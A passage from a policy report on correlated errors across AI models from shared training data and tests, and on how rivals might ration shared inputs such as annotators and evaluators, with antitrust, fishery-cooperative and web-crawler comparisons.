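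Repeated metaphors about rivers do little harm, so these studies are weaker evidence of shared faults than the error counts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models across 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation may not reflect shared faults, because nearly every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

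### How much shared data explains

Kim and colleagues examined what predicted whether two models would agree on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture (the network's basic design) added 7.6, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where a shared company added only 2.2 points and an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. Accurate models may agree partly because the questions they still get wrong are the hardest ones.

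Training data was not among the variables, and companies mostly keep it secret. Models from the same company probably share much of their data, so the figures for company may include some of the effect of that shared data.

Experiments can better isolate the effect of shared data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that sharing training data across decision systems reliably made the same people more likely to get bad outcomes from all of them. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended on how the researchers adapted the model.

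Preference data can carry faults from annotators into reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models trained on the same public collection. In a sample of that collection, when only one of two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to add jargon or make them vaguer. On the resulting pairs, the reward models on average disagreed with the majority of a new group of people more than half the time. Three commercial models acting as judges also showed some of the faults, so this dataset can't be the only source.

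Reward models trained on identical preference data can still differ. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on the same comparisons, starting from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama-based models favored words about achievement, such as "success". Training on more of the shared data narrowed the difference, but overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many.

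Much of the likeness seems to begin before developers use preference data. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured the likeness in four open models after each later stage of training. Each model's answers to a prompt were already very similar once it had learned to follow instructions, and preference training added only a little. In another experiment, they added a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich to a model's training examples. The model didn't adopt it and still compared time to a river most often. These preferences probably come from the web text that models learn from first, much of which competing developers share.

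Developers also train models on other models' answers. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the optional steps that AI agents take, such as looking up a reservation again before cancelling it. In a controlled experiment, an agent trained on a teacher model's answers became more like the teacher and less like an unrelated model.

Shared data therefore causes shared faults, though preference data probably contributes less than web text. No study has measured how much of the overlap between commercial models preference data explains.

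### The case for sharing

Sharing doesn't by itself increase the average number of faults. In the example of five models, each misses 10% however much their faults overlap. High overlap is safer against some dangers, such as an attacker who can try every model and needs only one to fail. If the faults are independent, at least one of the five models fails 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10% if the models share all their faults.

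Common tests make scores comparable, and without them Kim and colleagues could not have compared hundreds of models' errors. Open datasets also let small developers train on human judgements that they couldn't afford to collect. When a public dataset has a fault, one group of researchers can find it for everyone, whereas five private datasets might need five separate investigations. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their reward models extra examples in which the wordy, vague or otherwise faulty answer lost. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, a modest gain that is available to anyone who trains on the same collection.

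When employers use AI to screen applicants, uniformity can help some people and hurt others. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. But in a second simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the employers used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

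Employers themselves may lose from this. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that two firms can make worse hires overall by sharing an algorithm, even one that is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. This happens under a wide range of assumptions, but not all.

### Why a cap doesn't help, and what does

Even if each developer could use only half of a flawed preference dataset, its reward model could still learn to favour jargon. Limiting how many developers may use the dataset would reduce the overlap in their data only if those excluded found different data, and small developers might find none. Developers can reduce shared faults by adding sources and tests with different weaknesses.

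Choosing models from different companies often does little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of open models to judge whether simple claims were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly.

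A less accurate partner can cancel the benefit of pairing models from different families. By the formula for joint errors, two models that each miss 10% of faults, with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.36, both miss the same 4.2% of faults. Replacing one with a model from another family might lower ρ to 0.26 and the share missed by both to 3.3%. But if the replacement misses 15% of faults, that share is 4.3%, slightly worse than with the original pair.

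It may be possible to find models that are both different and good. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for such variety among 38 models by testing how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together, since answers with similar patterns compress better. Groups of five models chosen for variety on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

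Evaluators can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check can't catch two models that consistently give the same wrong answer.

Developers can keep a common test for comparison and add independent ones. Suppose five developers share a test that misses a tenth of faults, leaving those faults in all five models. If each developer adds its own test that catches half of what is left, each model keeps 5% of faults, but only 0.3% remain in all five (0.1 × 0.5⁵). This works only if the extra tests have different gaps. If the developers buy them from the same vendor, or have the same language model write them, the tests could easily miss the same faults.

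## Who could set and enforce limits on AI developers

The pumpers of Raymond Basin could divide their water because a survey had measured it, a watermaster recorded how much each of them took, and a court could bind them all. Developers who wanted to ration an AI input would need similar ways to measure the supply, record each developer's use and bind every developer to the limits. Most of this already exists for tests that an organiser scores on its own computers, but hardly any of it exists for annotators and expert testers.

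| Requirement | Tests that the organiser scores | Annotators | Expert testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined pool and membership | The organiser registers each team | Each vendor knows only its own workers | Nobody has agreed who counts as one |
| A measured stock | The organiser can compare reused items with held-back ones | Vendors could estimate it from the overlap between their lists | A government survey could count them |
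| A record of withdrawals | The organiser logs every submission | Vendors and developers have payroll records | Employers have payroll records |
| A rule for dividing the total | The organiser can set one | Only a government could safely impose one | Only a government could safely impose one |
| Checks | The organiser, though teams may open extra accounts | A government with power to inspect records | A government with power to inspect records |
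| Graduated penalties | A delay, then loss of ranking, then a ban | Warnings and fines from a regulator | Fines, or loss of accreditation if a scheme existed |
| A way to settle disputes | An appeal to the organiser | The courts, slowly | The courts, slowly |

Test organisers can set limits most easily because they own what they are rationing and don't need rivals to agree. Arena, for example, can decide how many votes to allocate to each model. But an organiser can't easily measure how much reliability a test has left. It can keep some items back and check whether recent models do worse on them than on the rest, but each check uses up some of the reserve.

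Labour is much harder to meter than computing power. Garrido-Merchán, following work by Sastry and colleagues, describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, partly because a few companies make the chips. Annotators work from home in many countries, often for several vendors. A developer could also hide part of its demand by buying finished datasets instead of hours of labour.

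A government could order companies to hand over their records. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't make developers report how many hours of annotation or expert testing they bought, and it sets no limit on either.

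### Two attempts to apply Ostrom's principles

Garrido-Merchán rates how well existing institutions apply each of Ostrom's eight principles to each of five AI resources. Graduated sanctions receive some of the lowest ratings. For instance, when hospitals train a model together without exchanging patient records, the only penalty for a member that sends corrupted updates is expulsion. That assessment seems right for many volunteer projects, but a test organiser can use milder penalties, such as marking a score as provisional or making a team wait before its next submission.

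Garrido-Merchán also claims that institutions which pool several resources last, while those that pool only one are fragile. The ratings behind this claim are Garrido-Merchán's own judgements, "a map, not a measurement", and many of the examples are too recent to show whether they will last. One is BLOOM, an open language model that a large group of researchers built on a public supercomputer and released in 2022. The Los Angeles basins, however, have lasted for decades by pooling only water. The claim makes more sense for people who want to build an alternative to the big developers, since a data cooperative without computing power still depends on a company that has it. People who only want to limit submissions to one test don't need to share energy and chips first.

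The other attempt is *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021), a guide from Mozilla and Indiana University's Ostrom Workshop. It turns each principle into questions for people who run a shared dataset, and recommends separate rules for data, money and contributors' time, with penalties that depend on intent and harm. This advice is useful for a jointly funded preference dataset. Open Future's *Commons-based Data Set Governance for AI* (2024) warns that it is hard to monitor whether developers have trained on a shared dataset unless they disclose their data.

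Ruhaak and colleagues assume a group that has already decided to organise around a common purpose, which competing developers have not done. They interpret the principle that governments should accept users' right to organise mostly as a matter of obeying laws such as data protection. For competing developers, competition law is the bigger obstacle. Their guide also recommends giving everyone affected by a rule some influence over it. If the rule rations annotators' work, that includes the annotators, who have no counterpart in a fishery or an aquifer.

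### When an agreement between rivals is illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most cooperation by its overall effect on competition, under the "rule of reason", but they condemn price-fixing and a few other practices outright. From the outside, a joint limit on purchases meant to conserve a shared resource can be indistinguishable from price-fixing by a buyers' cartel. Suppose developers together buy 100,000 hours of annotation a month at $50 an hour. To conserve the pool, they agree to buy only 80,000, and the weaker demand pushes the rate down to $40. Their monthly bill falls from $5 million to $3.2 million, and annotators lose 36% of their income.

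According to the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025), companies that compete for staff may commit a crime if they agree not to hire or approach each other's employees, even if the agreement is informal and nobody acts on it. This includes promises not to make cold calls or to ask the other company's permission first. Employers can compete for workers even if they don't sell the same product. An AI company that promised not to recruit from METR would therefore run a legal risk, even if both sides only wanted to keep experienced mentors in independent bodies.

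The same rules cover independent contractors, including many annotators. A joint minimum rate of pay might also be illegal, because agreeing on a starting point for pay can count as wage-fixing. Each developer could set its own minimum, or a government could set one for all of them. Exchanging pay data through a third party doesn't make the exchange lawful. In 2023 the Justice Department settled with poultry companies that had allegedly shared wage data both directly and through a consulting firm. Any registry of annotators would have to keep pay and contract terms from rival buyers.

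The guidelines may allow a restriction that is a minor part of a genuine joint project and reasonably necessary to it. An evaluator and a developer might be able to agree not to recruit each other's audit staff until the audit ends. A general promise not to recruit each other's evaluators would be much harder to defend.

The guidelines don't have the force of law. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), dissented because they were issued days before a change of administration, according to Mondaq's *Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Release Guidelines on Business Practices*. But the guidelines rest on old statutes that the government has already used against technology companies. In 2010 it sued Google, Apple, Intel and three others over promises not to cold-call each other's employees, and four of the six later paid $415 million to settle the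 workers' claims. Criminal cases have been harder to win. Juries acquitted the defendants of the antitrust charges in several early trials, and the first guilty verdict in a wage-fixing trial came only in April 2025.

The European Commission issued its first fines involving a no-hire agreement in June 2025. It fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a total of €329 million for agreeing not to poach each other's staff, exchanging sensitive information and dividing up national markets. EU law exempts agreements that bring technical or economic progress if the companies involved can show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is necessary, and that real competition survives.

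Limits on hiring evaluators would also differ from limits on fishing because people have a right to choose where they work. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees everyone the right to pursue a freely chosen occupation, so even a government would need a very good reason to stop an evaluator from joining OpenAI.

### The Pacific whiting cooperative

Some fishing companies did find a lawful way to divide a limited resource. In 1997 four American companies, with ten vessels in total, held every licence to catch Pacific whiting and process it on the same ship. The government limited that year's US catch to 232,000 tonnes and reserved 70,400 tonnes for this fleet. The companies had no individual shares, so they raced to fish. They proposed a cooperative that would divide the 70,400 tonnes in fixed proportions.

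*Justice Department Approves Fish Catchers/Processors Proposal* (1997) announced that the plan was unlikely to harm competition. The government had already fixed the total catch, so ending the race to catch fish wouldn't mean fewer fish for customers. The companies would still process and sell their fish separately. The main product was surimi, the fish paste in imitation crab, and whiting supplied only about 4% of the world's surimi. The Department of Justice later repeated this reasoning in a letter about Alaskan pollock.

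Mundt, MacGregor, Happel, Falconer, Zulauf & Hall's *Whiting Conservation Cooperative Request For Business Review Letter* (1997) put the gain in productivity at 18% to 24%. That estimate came from unnamed people in the industry, but it is plausible because processors turned between 12% and 20% of the fish's weight into finished product, and a crew that isn't racing can get more out of each fish. Slower fishing would also let crews avoid salmon and rockfish, some of which were scarce.

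The lawyers included safeguards that barred members from discussing purchasing, processing or sales with one another and let the cooperative expel anyone who did. Members also promised not to move their spare capacity into the neighbouring fleet of factory ships, which would have shifted the race to that fleet.

Nobody outside the AI industry has fixed a total for developers to divide, but a public testing institute could. Suppose it has 50 weeks of expert time a year and five developers want their models tested before release. If it serves whoever books first, each developer has a reason to book early and often, even without a model ready. The institute could instead give each developer nine weeks, keep five for newcomers, and arrange any swaps itself, so that rivals never have to discuss release dates. The whiting decision would help the developers much less if they chose the 50-week limit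 themselves.

### The request for an exemption

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" their cooperation on safety. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the essay and that OpenAI had already worked with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

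Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged agreement as a potential harm to paying subscribers. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Public statements don't prove that the companies made an agreement, but developers who announced a joint quota on safety grounds would supply the same kind of evidence.

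Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Ferguson, speaking personally, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want one while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration's view had hardened by the time Law360 published *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, where "moat" means a barrier to competitors. The title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* indicates that Europe's chief enforcer sees competition as part of the protection. A US official quoted in that article was more open and wanted to hear details before judging any collaboration. Some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

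*AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most rejected a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, the procedure the whiting companies used. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected that defence.

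General guidance on cooperation between competitors is also currently missing. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and sought ideas for new ones in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). They were still working on the new guidelines that July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked its panel what to include.

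Existing antitrust law may be enough for the more useful kinds of sharing. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but even they propose a way to structure safety talks. US law also partially protects joint research ventures that notify the government. Courts must weigh the ventures' effects rather than condemn them outright, and a venture that loses pays ordinary instead of triple damages. These protections could suit a shared preference dataset or a common test design, but a joint cap on hiring would be far harder to defend.

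### How websites responded to AI crawlers

Web text shows what can happen when users of a shared resource never agree on a limit. AI companies copied what they could, and website owners responded individually. Many used robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Compliance is voluntary, since a crawler can ignore the file or give a false name.

Some owners went further and installed software that obstructs crawlers. Anubis, for example, makes a visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before it shows the page. A one-second puzzle barely delays a reader, but a crawler that has to solve it ten million times needs about 116 days of processing. This resembles a pumping fee, but it produces no income to help sites like Wikimedia, where crawlers caused most of the expensive traffic.

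A 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, cited by Noroozian and colleagues, found that within a year robots.txt files had closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of the collection. These figures cover what owners asked for, and crawlers may have taken some of the text anyway.

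The restrictions also affected people who had done no harm. Noroozian and colleagues explain that robots.txt can't reliably distinguish crawlers that gather training data from those that serve search engines or public archives, so an owner who blocks the first may also block the others. Several standards groups, including one at the Internet Engineering Task Force, have been working on ways for owners to say which uses they allow. In 2025 many of these groups still needed more participants, and a better signal would restrain only the crawlers that obey it.

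Other owners began to charge for access. In 2024 Reddit reportedly licensed its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year, and Stack Overflow signed deals with Google and OpenAI. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites and testing a system that charges crawlers for each page.

Companies that crawled the web early gained most because they kept their copies, while later arrivals faced locked or expensive sites. Platforms that own a large archive also gained, although their users wrote it. Noroozian and colleagues worry that AI development will become concentrated among the companies that can afford to buy data. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares the industry's use of shared knowledge to the enclosure of English common land. Williams estimates that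 only a few billion dollars will flow back to the people who created that knowledge, including about $1.5 billion from Anthropic's settlement over books. Williams exaggerates the contrast by comparing the total with the trillions in revenue that AI companies hope to earn but may not. The estimate also leaves out what the public gains from using the models. Still, very little of the money has reached the volunteers who write encyclopedia articles or answer programming questions.

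Exclusive contracts for expert data could shut out newcomers in much the same way.

### Industry bodies, national regulators and treaties

Any body that rations inputs has to see figures that developers would rather hide. Rivals could infer what a developer's next model will be good at from its annotation hours in each field, and when the model will be released from its test bookings. The Los Angeles watermaster could publish how much water each user pumped because water use isn't much of a trade secret. An industry body would need an independent official who sees each company's figures and publishes only totals. A national regulator can demand the figures by law and punish leaks. An international body would have to rely on information from governments, which may regard tests of models' hacking or biological weapons capabilities as state secrets.

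Newcomers would probably do worst under an industry body, because existing users would write the rules. The whiting cooperative included every licensed company, but the government had stopped issuing licences, so anyone else had to buy an existing one. The cooperative, now called PWCC, lists three member companies, down from four. A regulator can reserve a share for newcomers or auction it, although large companies will lobby against this. Countries can also hold places for latecomers. In 1988 members of the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio use between countries, reserved a satellite position in certain frequency bands for every member, including those without satellites. This was fairer than first come, first served, but many positions stayed empty for years.

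Developers who refuse to join can undo much of what the members save. If the members of the invented fishery held their fleet at the ideal 160 boats, a single outsider would earn the most by adding 80 boats, and the stock would fall from 60,000 tonnes to 40,000. An industry body can do little to stop outsiders. A regulator can bind foreign companies that sell in its market, as the EU's AI Act does, but not those that hire the same annotators and sell elsewhere. American labelling firms already work for Chinese laboratories, so a US cap on American developers could leave more annotator hours for their competitors.

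A treaty could in principle cover everyone, but agreeing on one can take years even when only two countries are involved, as happened with whiting. The fish swim between American and Canadian waters, and Canadian boats caught 71,000 tonnes in 1995 and 91,000 in 1996. The US cooperative had no say over that catch. For much of the 1990s the two governments couldn't agree how to divide the total, and their combined quotas exceeded what scientists had recommended by more than a tenth. In 2003 they signed a treaty fixing each country's percentage. Both countries already had fishery agencies, catch records and a scientific estimate of the stock, none of which has an equivalent for annotators or expert testers.
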